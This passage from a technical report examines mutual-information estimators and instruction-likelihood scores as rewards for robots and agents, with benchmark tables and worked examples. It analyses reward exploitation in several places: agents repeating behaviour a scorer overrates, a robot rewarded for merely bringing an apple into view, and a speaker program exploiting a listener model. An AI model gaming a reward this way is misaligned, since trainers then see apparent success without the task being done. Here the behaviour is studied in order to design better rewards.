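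InfoNCE scores each true pair against the mismatched pairs in the same batch, so K is the batch size. With batches of 64, the estimates flattened at log 64 = 4.16 nats, the log K ceiling derived earlier. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, used the same batch size and raised the true value by 2 nats every 4,000 training steps. They compared InfoNCE with NWJ, which has no ceiling. NWJ takes the average score f of the true pairs and subtracts the average of exp(f − 1) over mismatched pairs, which a single high-scoring pair can dominate.

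The table gives the variance and the size of the bias for three estimators on the plain version of the task. InfoNCE and NWJ always underestimate the true value in expectation.

| True value (nats) | InfoNCE: bias, variance | NWJ: bias, variance | SMILE: bias, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.04 | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.30, 0.12 |
| 6 | 2.31, 0.02 | 0.75, 1.36 | 0.32, 0.20 |
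| 8 | 4.00, 0.01 | 2.30, 16.5 | 0.18, 0.28 |
| 10 | 5.89, 0.00 | 2.97, 99.0 | 0.03, 0.34 |

At 10 nats, InfoNCE returned about 4.1 with almost no variation. Song and Ermon prove that NWJ's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n with n mismatched samples, even when the network has learned the exact ratio of probabilities. The same exponential growth is why sampled sums need so many samples. Between 6 and 10 nats, the measured variance grew 73-fold, while the bound grows about 55-fold (e⁴). The measured variance of 99 is only a rough guide, because Song and Ermon also report a mean squared error of 28.4 for the same case, which can't be smaller than the variance.

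SMILE, the paper's own estimator, limits each exponential in the average over mismatched pairs to the range from e^−τ to e^τ. Here τ is a cut-off, not a trajectory, and the table uses τ = 1. When the true value is 10 nats, cubing y raises SMILE's bias from 0.03 to 2.16. The same change raises the bias from 0.17 to 3.55 for a method that fits separate probability models to x, to y and to the pair. This second method is the closest to scoring text with a language model, and it worked only when the model suited the data.

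### When the likelihood is exact

A trainer who can compute p(τ|g) is better placed than someone with samples alone. Poole and colleagues tested this case too, by giving the estimators the exact probability of y given x. InfoNCE still reached only 4.8 nats when the true value was 10, so an exact numerator doesn't lift the ceiling. A version of NWJ that had to learn only the marginal returned 2.0, 4.0, 6.0, 8.0 and 10.0 for the five true values. In the notation for rewards, it computes

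average of log [p(τ|g) / q(τ)] + 1 − average of p(τ) / q(τ)

Without the last two terms, this is the trajectory-side reward with an estimated denominator, and its average is too high by KL(p‖q). Adding those terms makes the estimate a lower bound, because the average of p(τ)/q(τ) equals 1 when q is exact and otherwise exceeds 1 by at least the KL divergence.

The correction works for an average but not for a single reward. In the kitchen example where q gave filling the kettle a tenth of its true probability, the KL divergence raised the average by 0.085 nats, and the correction would lower it by 0.48 nats. For the kettle-filling episode itself, the correction would subtract 9 nats to remove an excess of 2.3. The marginal in the Gaussian task is also unusually easy to estimate, because the distribution of y alone doesn't depend on the correlation, whereas an agent's p(τ) changes with every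 update.

Song and Ermon also tested whether estimates are additive. They took two unrelated images as x and the top rows of both as y, which should give twice the mutual information of one image and its top rows. The estimators that learn to tell true pairs from mismatched ones gave a ratio near 1 unless very few rows were visible. Separate probability models gave almost exactly 2, but they failed a simpler test because their estimates for independent inputs were not zero. If descaling the kettle and clearing the table are unrelated tasks, an agent told to do both should earn about the sum of the two rewards, but it earns little more than for one task when the reward estimate has a low ceiling.

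### Stable estimates that are wrong

Later benchmarks show the same pattern on other data. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) tests estimators on Gaussian data, images and text, and finds that none is best on all three. On Gaussian data with 10 bits (6.9 nats) of mutual information, InfoNCE had a mean squared error of 18.4, compared with 1.3 for SMILE without clipping.

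InfoNCE had generally beaten the alternatives on another set of distributions, which *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) revisits. But low variance is a poor reason to trust it. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), the variance of InfoNCE across ten runs on correlated normal data with 8 nats of mutual information fell from 0.064 with 100 training pairs to 0.000006 with 31,622. In the same benchmark, its error grew steadily with the true value.

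Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. Adding the same amount to every score on a list doesn't change which partner the network picks, so the scores have no fixed zero. They fix the zero by adding an extra class, called an anchor, to the task. With batches of 64, they found that this version followed the true value most closely on Gaussians, images and text embeddings.

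### Human answers as the truth

Woodrow and Piech asked whether a language model can estimate PMI from a prompt alone, with the model stating probabilities in its reply. They took the true values from three sets of human answers:

- In word association, people read a cue and give the first word that comes to mind. The set contains 10,469 different responses.
- For emotion labels, three to five raters read a comment from Reddit and choose from 28 emotions, with more than one allowed.
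- In textual entailment, 100 annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

As with SHOVE and PUSH earlier, both the conditional probability and the prior are calculated from the answer counts. Woodrow and Piech tested 500 input-answer pairs from each set and kept 200 others to develop the prompts. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the pairs in the true order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The results below come from Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 model.

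To find out which of the two matters more for PMI, Woodrow and Piech computed

R = variance of log p(y) / variance of log p(y|x)

over the pairs in each set. R is 3.9 for word association, 2.7 for emotions and 0.07 for entailment. Responses in word association range from everyday words to ones that hardly anybody gives, so their priors differ by several powers of ten, and the order of the pairs by PMI is largely the order of the answers by rarity. Entailment has only three labels, and how strongly the annotators agreed on a pair matters far more than how common its label is.

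| Method | Word association | Emotion labels | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prior alone, input ignored | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Contrastive score, no prior | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Contrastive score and estimated prior | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Direct question and estimated prior | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| PromptNCE and estimated prior | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE and true prior | 0.88 | 0.65 | essentially unchanged |

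The contrastive score is the probability the model assigns to the true answer in a list of five candidates (three for entailment). The direct question shows the model one answer and asks how likely it is. PromptNCE adds an option for unlisted answers. Asking for the PMI as a single number scored 0.48 on word association and 0.34 on emotions, worse in both cases than asking for its two terms.

R predicts these results well. Adding an estimated prior to the contrastive score more than triples the correlation on word association but has no effect on entailment. Replacing the estimated prior with the true one raises PromptNCE from 0.70 to 0.88 on word association and barely changes the result on entailment. Because R requires the true probabilities, it can explain results afterwards, but a trainer can't use it to predict whether the prior will matter.

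For an agent, R depends on which episodes the trainer compares. R is zero within a group of trajectories for one instruction, because log p(g) doesn't vary. It is also zero when the trainer samples instructions uniformly from a list. In a log of real requests, some tasks are a thousand times as common as others, so log p(g) varies and the case is closer to word association.

The other rows of the table are less impressive when compared with the first, which uses the true prior alone. On word association, PromptNCE with the true prior reaches 0.88, but the prior reaches 0.86 without the cue. On emotions, PromptNCE with the true prior scores 0.65, and the prior gives a better ranking without the comments. This may be partly because three to five raters give only a rough measure of the true conditional.

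The sizes of the model's estimates are also wrong. This matters because a difference between two logs can rank badly even when each term ranks acceptably, if one term's spread is so wide that it dominates the difference. Woodrow and Piech used pairs with known PMI to rescale the conditional estimates while keeping their order, a correction that a trainer with no known values can't make. In a run with 25 candidates, it raised PromptNCE's correlation on emotions from 0.47 to 0.66.

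To help the model, the prior prompt also includes four examples from the data set and a few label names. For word association, it also gives base rates of 0.001 to 0.01 for very common responses such as WATER and 0.00001 to 0.0001 for most words. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's priors for words had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a question without this information. A trainer with a log of past requests could instead estimate the prior by counting how often each instruction appears.

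### Room for answers that are not on the list

When a model has to divide all its probability among five candidates, their probabilities sum to 1 even if most people give answers that aren't on the list. Suppose 10% of people give the true answer to one cue, 90% give the true answer to another, and almost nobody gives any of the other four candidates. Restricting the answers to the list raises both figures to nearly 100%. The first estimate is then 2.3 nats too high and the second is 0.1 nats too high, so the difference between the cues disappears.

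PromptNCE adds an option called OTHER, which takes the probability of every answer that isn't on the list. When only the conditional was scored, adding OTHER raised the rank correlation from 0.21 to 0.45 on word association and from 0.22 to 0.27 on emotions, but left it at 0.80 on entailment. The gain was smaller when the list left out fewer answers. Five candidates cover 0.05% of the responses in word association and 18% of the emotions, while three cover every label in entailment.

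The table shows that little of this gain remains in the full PMI because, on word association, errors in the prior outweigh it. The results for the conditional alone are the better guide when rewards are compared within a group of trajectories.

OTHER, like the anchor class, keeps the listed candidates from having to account for everything. Without OTHER, if the kitchen robot mops the floor and the scorer must choose among clearing the table, washing the dishes and descaling the kettle, one of them will get a high posterior. Dividing token probabilities by their total for a list has the same drawback. A scorer with an OTHER option could give it most of the probability, but might also count "remove the limescale" as OTHER when the listed wording is "descale the kettle". Woodrow and Piech note that this is correct for the probability of an exact wording, but a trainer who cares about the task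 would want the paraphrase to count.

A larger candidate list can make PMI estimates worse. On emotions, going from 5 to 20 candidates cut the model's probability for OTHER from 0.34 to 0.11, and PromptNCE's correlation with the true PMI fell from 0.56 to 0.47. From 10 candidates on, the correlation was within one standard error of that of the version without OTHER. With 25 candidates, the conditional estimates ranked slightly better than with 5 (0.33 against 0.27), but the full PMI ranked worse even with the true prior (0.55 against 0.65). Unlike a sampled sum over exact likelihoods, probabilities written in a model's reply aren't guaranteed to get more accurate as K grows.

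### Asking again does not help much

Woodrow and Piech asked GPT-5.2 directly for the conditional probability for each of 50 word pairs, ten times per pair. The answers varied a good deal, with a median standard deviation of 35% of the mean, but the average correlation between rankings from different runs was 0.86. The rankings' correlation with the truth was only 0.43, and averaging all ten runs raised it only to 0.44.

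The usual formula for averaging noisy measurements gives a limit of about 0.43/√0.86 = 0.46, however many runs are averaged. Most of the error therefore comes from the model's estimates of what is likely, and steady rewards across repeated calls are little evidence that the rewards are right. Adding three or eight worked examples to the prompt did not consistently improve results in tests on 80 pairs, and a prompt that emphasized the distribution of answers made the rankings worse. These results come from one model and a small sample, but they agree with the simulations, in which the most repeatable estimator was also the most biased.

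### Token probabilities and the student summaries

Instead of asking for a probability, one can read it off the model's tokens. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this to judge peer reviews of scientific papers. Their method, GEM, computes how much a candidate review raises the log-probability of another reviewer's text:

score = log p(reference review | candidate review) − log p(reference review)

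The second term is what this report calls an unconditional score, except that a prompt surrounds the text. Before scoring, a language model rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that shared phrasing doesn't count as shared information. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, this raised the rank correlation with the grades from 0.30 to 0.43.

The true PMI of two reviews is unknown, but Xu and colleagues created pairs whose PMI order is known by replacing human reviews with ones a model had written from the paper's abstract alone. GEM's average score fell by 0.19 standard deviations. The average score of a variant that conditions both terms on the abstract, much as a trainer can condition them on the starting state, fell by 0.57. GPT-4o, grading the reviews directly, rated the model-written ones 0.72 standard deviations higher.

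Woodrow and Piech ran GEM on their own data. With Llama 3.1 70B, its conditional estimates had rank correlations of 0.43 on word association, 0.26 on emotions and 0.55 on entailment, so it nearly matched PromptNCE on the first two. With Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.24, 0.16 and 0.15.

GEM did much worse on a task with longer texts. An experienced teacher summarised what each of 100 programming students understood, based on four consecutive versions of the student's code. Woodrow and Piech compared each summary with a generic one that could describe any student. A good metric should give the teacher's summary a higher score, both when paired with the code it was based on and when paired with code the student wrote later.

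| Method | Teacher's summary scored higher, same code | Teacher's summary scored higher, later code |
|---|---|---|
| PromptNCE | 88.0% | 73.5% |
| Contrastive score without OTHER | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| GEM, 8 billion parameters | 27.3% | 18.4% |

Chance is 50%, so GEM systematically preferred the generic summary. The error must lie in the probability of the program given the summary, because the normalising term, log p(program), is the same for both summaries and cancels. One possible cause is that a generic description of a beginners' course makes every beginner's program more likely, while a list of one student's misconceptions reads less like the text that usually precedes code. A contrastive score would be less affected, because it compares programs under the same summary.

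The comparison isn't entirely fair to GEM, which ran on a small model while the prompted methods used a much larger one. The larger Llama had done far better on the labels. The teacher's summaries also differ so plainly from generic ones that a scorer could pass this test and still fail to rank two competent summaries. Student programs are still the closest thing to trajectories in these experiments. The other answers are single words or short labels, and none of the inputs is a record of an agent's actions. Woodrow and Piech use PMI only to evaluate text, and no agent in these experiments could learn which texts a scorer overrates.

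## Scoring recorded trajectories by the instruction they suggest

Nobody can calculate the true PMI between a robot's video and its instruction, but a trainer can check whether a score falls when the video or the instruction is wrong. Lubana and colleagues ran this check on their own reward, which is the log-probability of the instruction given the video, with no prior subtracted.

### Spoiling the video

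Their trajectories come from VIMABench, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its instructions mix words and pictures, so Lubana and colleagues replaced each picture with a description such as "blue-green polka-dotted flower". This was practical for seven of the thirteen tasks. A scripted policy with full access to the simulator produced about 270,000 trajectories for training the adapter network and 30,000 for testing it. The vision model (300 million parameters) and the language model (1 billion) stayed fixed during training.

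For the test, they played each video backwards, repeated one of its frames throughout, swapped one frame for a frame from another video, or used a different video. They also compared three ways of training the adapter. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the instruction given a successful video. Contrastive training also lowers that probability for reversed and frozen videos. A third version adds a True-or-False question about whether the video solves the instruction. The table gives average log-probabilities for three of the tasks, in nats if the logarithms are natural.

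| Task | Adapter training | Correct video | Reversed | Frozen | One frame swapped | Wrong video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put all matching objects into a container | Maximum likelihood | −0.80 | −1.18 | −1.14 | −7.03 | −37.49 |
| | Contrastive | −1.52 | −77.28 | −44.30 | −25.49 | −49.51 |
| Put one object into a container | Maximum likelihood | −4.56 | −5.72 | −7.16 | −15.21 | −37.85 |
| | Contrastive | −6.55 | −32.30 | −19.33 | −19.21 | −34.81 |
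| Rotate an object | Maximum likelihood | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.12 | −11.24 | −34.83 |
| | Contrastive | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −10.26 | −33.98 |

The instruction is the same all along a row, so log p(g) cancels and the missing prior can't distort these comparisons.

With maximum-likelihood training, reversing the video lowers the score by at most 2.4 nats on any of the seven tasks, while a single foreign frame lowers it by between 6 and 20 nats. The score therefore depends mostly on what is in view and very little on what the robot does. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the adapter learned.

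The frozen video's score is a rough estimate of the instruction prior given the scene. Subtracting it from the correct video's score leaves 0.34 nats for the matching objects, 2.60 for the single object and 0.02 for the rotation. In the first task, the instruction asks for objects that match the container, so one picture of the table may be enough to infer most of it. The estimate is rough because a frozen video is unlike anything in the maximum-likelihood training data, and because the repeated frame can come from late in the episode, when the object is already in place.

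Contrastive training produces wide score gaps on most tasks, but the model was trained specifically to reject reversed and frozen videos. Its scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities of an instruction. In the first task, the reversed video scores 28 nats below a wrong video, even though it shows all the right objects. Subtracting a log-prior from such a score wouldn't give a PMI. On the rotation task, even contrastive training didn't help, and the robot would receive as much reward for a still picture as for turning the object.

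The gap of about 37 nats between the correct and the wrong video in the first row isn't a PMI either. If the seven tasks are equally common and the first has 1,000 equally likely instructions, no trajectory can have a PMI above log 7000 = 8.9 nats. Averaging log-probabilities instead of probabilities inflates the gap, as it does in a sampled sum.

### Changing the instruction

In a second test, Lubana and colleagues kept the correct video and changed the instruction to name other objects, colours or textures from the same scene. These are the results with maximum-likelihood training.

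| Task | Correct instruction | Other objects | Other colours | Other textures | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put all matching objects into a container | −0.81 | −12.96 | −4.17 | −12.07 | −30.06 |
| Put one object into a container | −4.50 | −17.48 | −8.91 | −28.79 | −48.45 |
| Rotate an object | −4.10 | −3.99 | −6.38 | −12.97 | −23.88 |

Here the missing prior does matter. For the correct instruction g and an altered one g′,

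PMI(g; τ) − PMI(g′; τ) = [log p(g|τ) − log p(g′|τ)] − [log p(g) − log p(g′)]

The table gives only the first bracket. Changing the colours lowers the score by 2.3 to 8.9 nats, depending on the task. If the altered instruction was less likely to begin with, some of that drop would appear after any video. Lubana and colleagues warn that the texts they compare differ in length, generally by 2 to 4 tokens. If changing "yellow" to "red-blue" adds two tokens and each lowers the score by 1.5 nats, the change in wording accounts for 3 nats.

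The drops of 20 to 84 nats after changing everything are much less likely to come from differences in the prior, because a benchmark that fills templates from fixed lists shouldn't have priors that far apart. One could check this by averaging the probability of each altered instruction over the other recorded videos, which gives the sampled estimate of p(g).

Naming a different object barely changed the score on two of the seven tasks. In the rotation task, it raised the score slightly, although Lubana and colleagues write that the correct instruction scores highest on every task.

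A missing prior also distorts comparisons between tasks. In one task, the robot must move an object through several containers and then put it back, so the instruction is long and specific. Correct videos of this task score −6.22, while reversed videos of the matching-objects task score −1.18. A filter that used a cut-off of −2 for both tasks would keep most of the reversed videos and discard most of the correct ones.

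### Words for whatever is in view

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, tried the same kind of score with off-the-shelf vision-language models and real robots. They found it less effective than asking the model whether the video shows the robot completing the task and using the log-probability of the answer "True", though they give no figures for the comparison. They hypothesize that the model gives a high probability to the name of any object that has appeared in the video. When the task is to peel an apple, for example, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as one comes into view, whether or not the robot peels it. This would also explain why Lubana's frozen videos scored so well.

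Subtracting a prior computed without the video doesn't solve this. Suppose that without the video, a model gives "peel" a probability of 0.02 and then "apple" a probability of 0.01, so the estimated prior for "peel apple" is 0.0002. If the video shows an apple, the probability of "apple" is 0.6 after any verb. The probability of "peel" rises to 0.10 if the robot peels the apple and stays at 0.02 if the robot only pushes it.

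| Normalising term | Peels the apple | Pushes the apple | No apple in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without video | 5.70 | 4.09 | 0 |
| Average over four instructions about different objects | 1.38 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Average over four instructions about the apple | 0.69 | −0.92 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot earns 4.09 of the 5.70 nats just for getting an apple in front of the camera. An exact prior would not fix this, because an apple in the video does make instructions about apples more likely, so even a correct PMI would measure the wrong thing for a reward.

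The second row compares "peel the apple" with three instructions about a towel, a drawer and a button, none of them in view. All four are equally likely beforehand. The apple alone now determines which instruction fits best, and the reward for peeling is only 0.04 nats higher than for pushing. In the third row, the alternatives are to slice, wash or push the apple, and pushing the apple now scores lower than ignoring it. The assumed probabilities of "peel", "slice", "wash" and "push" are 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the peeling video, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.14 for the pushing video, and 0.02 each without an apple. The factor of 0.6 appears in every term and cancels.

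If every trajectory in a group shows the apple equally well, the apple adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. The problem arises when the agent can control what is in view, or when a trainer compares episodes across instructions. Dividing by the probability of the instruction given the first frame also helps if the apple is visible from the start, but not if the robot has to find it.

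This remedy is an inference from the arithmetic, and there seems to be no published test of it on instruction likelihoods. Work on navigation gives some indirect support for the diagnosis. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) generates instructions for 783 recorded routes, ranks them with several scoring functions and checks how closely the top 400 resemble human instructions. Ranking by image-text similarity helped slightly on one measure but not on a related one that is sensitive to directions. The paper's explanation is that such a score can reflect landmarks without reflecting the route's direction.

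### Asking about completion instead

The "True" score has no explicit normalising term, but in an ideal case it contains one. Suppose a classifier learns to answer "True" for real pairs of trajectory and instruction and "False" for randomly mismatched ones, and sees equally many of both. Its odds of "True" are then p(τ, g) / (p(τ) p(g)), so

log p(True) − log p(False) = PMI(g; τ)

Such a classifier would give the PMI, but it would also have the apple problem. Chen and colleagues ask a stricter question, whether the video shows the task being completed, and a video of an apple being pushed doesn't show it being peeled. Their models were also never trained on this matching task, so the log-odds are at best loosely related to PMI.

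Chen and colleagues tested whether their score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful episodes, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. They also scored videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions and rescaled the table until each row and column summed to 1. Rescaling over instructions turns the scores for one video into shares of a total, and rescaling over videos corrects for instructions that score well with every video. The correct instruction received an average share of 0.420 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, compared with 0.149 for Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, and 0.05 by chance. Rescaling both ways also assumes that each video belongs to exactly one instruction, which makes the matching easier than it is for a trainer with a single new trajectory.

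The score also depends on formatting. Wrapping the same prompt in the model's chat format cut the average correlation between the score and the passage of time in successful videos from 0.945 to 0.500.

*CriticHack* (2026) comes closest to testing contrasting instructions about similar things. It uses Robometer to score each of 3,584 recorded attempts by a robot to open a particular drawer, first under the real instruction and then under one that names the distractor drawer, and subtracts the second score from the first. A successful attempt should then rank above one that opened the wrong drawer, but it did so in only 19% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

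The subtraction failed because naming the distractor drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the requested drawer and barely changed the scores of attempts that had opened the distractor. An unrelated instruction, "pick up the cup", lowered all scores to between 0.009 and 0.017. Robometer can evidently identify the kind of task in a recording but not whether the opened drawer is the one the instruction means, so an alternative instruction can't help distinguish the drawers.

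Robometer predicts success rather than scoring an instruction's words, so the result may not carry over to instruction likelihoods. On five of the seven tasks, Lubana's scorer assigned a log-probability 12 to 39 nats lower to an instruction naming the wrong objects than to the correct one, even though the wrong objects were in the scene. A trainer could run the same check before relying on a contrast set if the recordings include attempts that used the wrong object.

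### Exact sums over a list of goals

The normalising term can be exact for the chosen model when the possible tasks fit on a short list. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and a request such as "Can you pass me the red key?" The goal corresponds to the instruction, and the person's actions and words together correspond to the trajectory.

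CLIPS starts with the same probability for every goal on the list. For each goal, a planner estimates how much effort every possible action would take, and in the model, people choose actions that take less effort more often. After each action, CLIPS updates the weight of every goal by the same rule that gives the correct mixture token by token, with actions in place of tokens. When the person speaks, the update also uses a language model's probability for the words. Because CLIPS updates every goal, the posterior and the normalising term are exact under the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues score every goal because their lists are short enough and because sampling would add variance.

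CLIPS was tested on 30 problems in a grid of locked doors with four gems as possible goals, and on 25 problems in a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. The table gives the average posterior probability of the true goal.

| Evidence | Gems (4 goals) | Household (6–12 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

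For the gems, the prior is 0.25, so the average PMI is at most log(0.74/0.25) = 1.09 nats with both kinds of evidence and log(0.31/0.25) = 0.22 nats with actions alone. These are upper limits because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The maximum for a single problem is log 4 = 1.39 nats. Human judges gave the true gem a probability of 0.67, so the low values partly reflect problems in which several goals explain the same behaviour, and even an exact sum can't separate those goals.

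CLIPS avoids the difficulty with paraphrases because its prior covers goals rather than sentences. It scores the person's words by summing their probability over all the formal commands they could express. It also leaves its own actions out of the likelihood. Otherwise, it would treat its own inaction so far as evidence that the person's goal requires no help. The equivalent rule for a reward is that p(τ|g) must describe the policy that produced τ.

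Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that scoring every goal, plan and command becomes impractical when there are too many, and they suggest sampling methods that concentrate on the likely ones.

### How the alternatives change the score

A score that compares an instruction with others on a list depends on what those others are. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) shows this with a game in which a program describes one of two pictures, the target, and a person has to pick it out. A "speaker" model that sees only the target proposes descriptions. A "listener" model sees both pictures and computes how likely each description is to refer to the target, and the program uses the description with the highest score. For the same target, a park scene, it mentions a baseball bat when the other picture has no bat and a snake when the other picture has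 no snake.

How hard the game is also depends on the alternative. People picked the right picture 81% of the time in a test where the pictures had up to four differences, and 68% of the time when they differed in exactly one object. For a reward, a list of very different tasks, like the one with the towel and the drawer above, makes almost any attempt look successful. A list of near misses is a harder test, but the result is the PMI for a world in which only those near misses occur.

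Near-miss instructions that are really paraphrases of the given one lower the reward for a correct trajectory. With four equally likely instructions, including the given one, a trajectory that fits only the given instruction earns log 4 = 1.39 nats. If one of the other three is a paraphrase, the same trajectory earns log 2 = 0.69 nats, and the agent can't do anything to raise it.

Andreas and Klein also had to stop their program from exploiting the listener. Choosing descriptions by the listener's score alone gave the highest accuracy but less fluent sentences. Giving the speaker's probability a weight of 0.02 restored fluency to 4.8 out of 5, the same as for the speaker alone. Accuracy also rose with the number of sampled descriptions, from 66% for one to 83% for 100 and 85% for 1,000.

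### With and without the correction

No published study seems to compare different normalising terms on the same recorded agent trajectories. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) scores recorded demonstrations by how much the robot's states and actions reveal about each other, and the score does not involve an instruction. Lyu and colleagues score tool-use trajectories with one kind of prior, the unconditional score.

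An older experiment does test whether some correction is better than none. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, took recorded action sequences from four simulated settings, had models write instructions for them, and asked people to carry those instructions out. The base model writes the instruction with the highest p(g|τ) it can find. The corrected version collects 20 candidates and ranks them by

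λ log p(τ|g) + (1 − λ) log p(g|τ)

If the two models are consistent with Bayes' rule, then for a fixed trajectory this equals PMI(g; τ) + (1 − λ) log p(g) plus a constant. It therefore subtracts a fraction λ of the log-prior, like King and Flanigan's score for dialogues. The table shows how often people reached the right final state.

| Setting | Base model | Corrected | Instructions written by people |
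|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors (SAIL) | 62.8% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| Mixing coloured liquids (Alchemy) | 29.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Moving figures (Scene) | 31.3% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Arranging shapes (Tangrams) | 60.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |

With 50 action sequences per setting, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gains are large. They stayed about as large when Fried and colleagues gave both versions the same total number of models. The base model's instructions tend to leave out details, such as where a shape should go back. A vague instruction can be probable given many trajectories, so subtracting the prior lowers its score.

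Fried and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, which is closer to a reward. One model generates 40 action sequences for a fixed instruction, and a second scores the instruction given each sequence. Because the instruction is fixed, its prior cancels, and p(g|τ) ranks the sequences exactly as PMI would. In one example, the instruction is to walk along the blue carpet past two objects, but the base model's route goes too far and stops at a sofa. The second model scores a shorter route higher, because someone who meant the sofa would probably have said "go to the sofa". This score accounts for alternative instructions without listing them, because the probabilities of all possible instructions for a route add up to 1. If a route ends at the sofa, instructions that mention the sofa leave less probability for the others.

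Combining this score with the first model's own probability raised accuracy by 3.2 to 11.0 percentage points in the corridors and by 0 to 2.3 in the other settings. *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2018) later applied the same kind of ranking to visual navigation. Fried and colleagues kept the first model's probability in the score partly because the second model may be badly calibrated on sequences unlike those in its training data. All 40 candidates came from a model trained on correct action sequences, so the second model rarely had to score an unusual one.

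## Training agents in simulated environments

An agent in training can find and repeat whatever behaviour the reward scores too highly. Simulators and games are good places to watch for this because the software can also check whether the agent did the task.

### Skills with a prior that the designer chooses

Skill discovery replaces the instruction with an arbitrary code drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, so the prior doesn't need to be estimated. Eysenbach and colleagues give the agent a reward of log q(z|s) − log p(z) at every step, where q is a classifier that predicts the skill z from the state s. With N equally likely skills, −log p(z) is exactly log N. Adding this constant makes the reward zero when the classifier performs at chance and positive when it does better, so the agent has no reason to end the episode early as long as the classifier can recognise its skill.

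The reward's zero point also matters when the trainer cuts episodes short. Suppose there are 20 skills, and each eventually leaves the robot on the floor with broken sensors. The classifier can't tell the skills apart there, so log q(z|s) is −3.00 at every step, and ending the episode early would increase the agent's return. Subtracting the log prior makes the reward on the floor zero, so the return no longer depends on how long the robot lies there before the trainer restarts the episode.

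Eysenbach and colleagues write that the term keeps the reward from ever being negative, assuming that the classifier does better than chance. But the classifier can do worse than chance in a single state. If a skill enters a state that other skills usually occupy, and the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1%, the reward is −1.61 per step. An agent likely to stay there would still do better to end the episode. They support keeping the term with an argument, not a comparison of training runs.

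Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method, learns the prior p(z) during training instead of fixing it, and so favours skills that score well. Suppose the classifier gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3. The prior that maximises the average reward is then 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The weaker skill gets fewer episodes in which to improve, so it falls further behind. On a simulated running robot, Variational Intrinsic Control soon sampled only a handful of skills, while the fixed prior kept all of them in use. The prior may not be the only cause of this difference, because Variational Intrinsic Control in its original form also classifies only the final state of each episode.

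An exact prior doesn't ensure that the skills are useful. On a small grid, two skills that divide the squares evenly earn the maximum reward of log 2, whether they split the grid into left and right or top and bottom. A slight difference between states is enough for full reward if the classifier can detect it. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also reward randomness in the agent's actions, which encourages the skills to visit states that are farther apart.

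### A marginal from 500 sampled skills

Sharma and colleagues put the ratio on the trajectory side, so they have to estimate the denominator. A network q predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the skill z. The reward for one step is

r = log q(s′|s, z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′|s, zᵢ)], with z₁, …, z_L drawn from the prior

For numbered skills, the sum covers the whole list, so with 20 skills the reward is at most log 20 = 3.00 nats. Continuous skills are vectors of two to five numbers between −1 and 1. For these, L = 500 and the sum leaves out the given skill, so the reward has no log K ceiling.

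The missing ceiling probably does less harm here than it would with instructions. Nearby codes tend to produce similar movements, so a sample that lacks a skill's code can still cover the skill with a nearby one. In a regular grid, 500 codes would be about 0.09 apart in the two dimensions used for the four-legged Ant robot, but 0.58 apart in the five used for the humanoid. The network's predictions also have a fixed spread, so a step that lands exactly where the network predicts for its own skill, and three standard deviations from its prediction for every other skill, earns about 4.5 nats. If the spread could shrink during training, the same step might earn far more.

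The choice of inputs may also reduce the error from weighting all skills equally at every step. The prediction network doesn't receive the robot's position on the map, so when an Ant has walked east for a hundred steps, its location can't reveal which skill it is using, although its posture still might.

Each round of training for Ant collects about ten episodes, with one skill in each, but the denominator uses predictions for 500 skills. The agent hasn't just tried most of these skills, so the predictions for them may be out of date with its current behaviour.

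Sharma and colleagues report no runs with other values of L. Their closest comparison is between 20 discrete skills, where the sum covers every skill, and continuous skills, where it covers only a sample. The continuous skills were more diverse and worked better for planning routes, but the change of skill space could fully explain both results.

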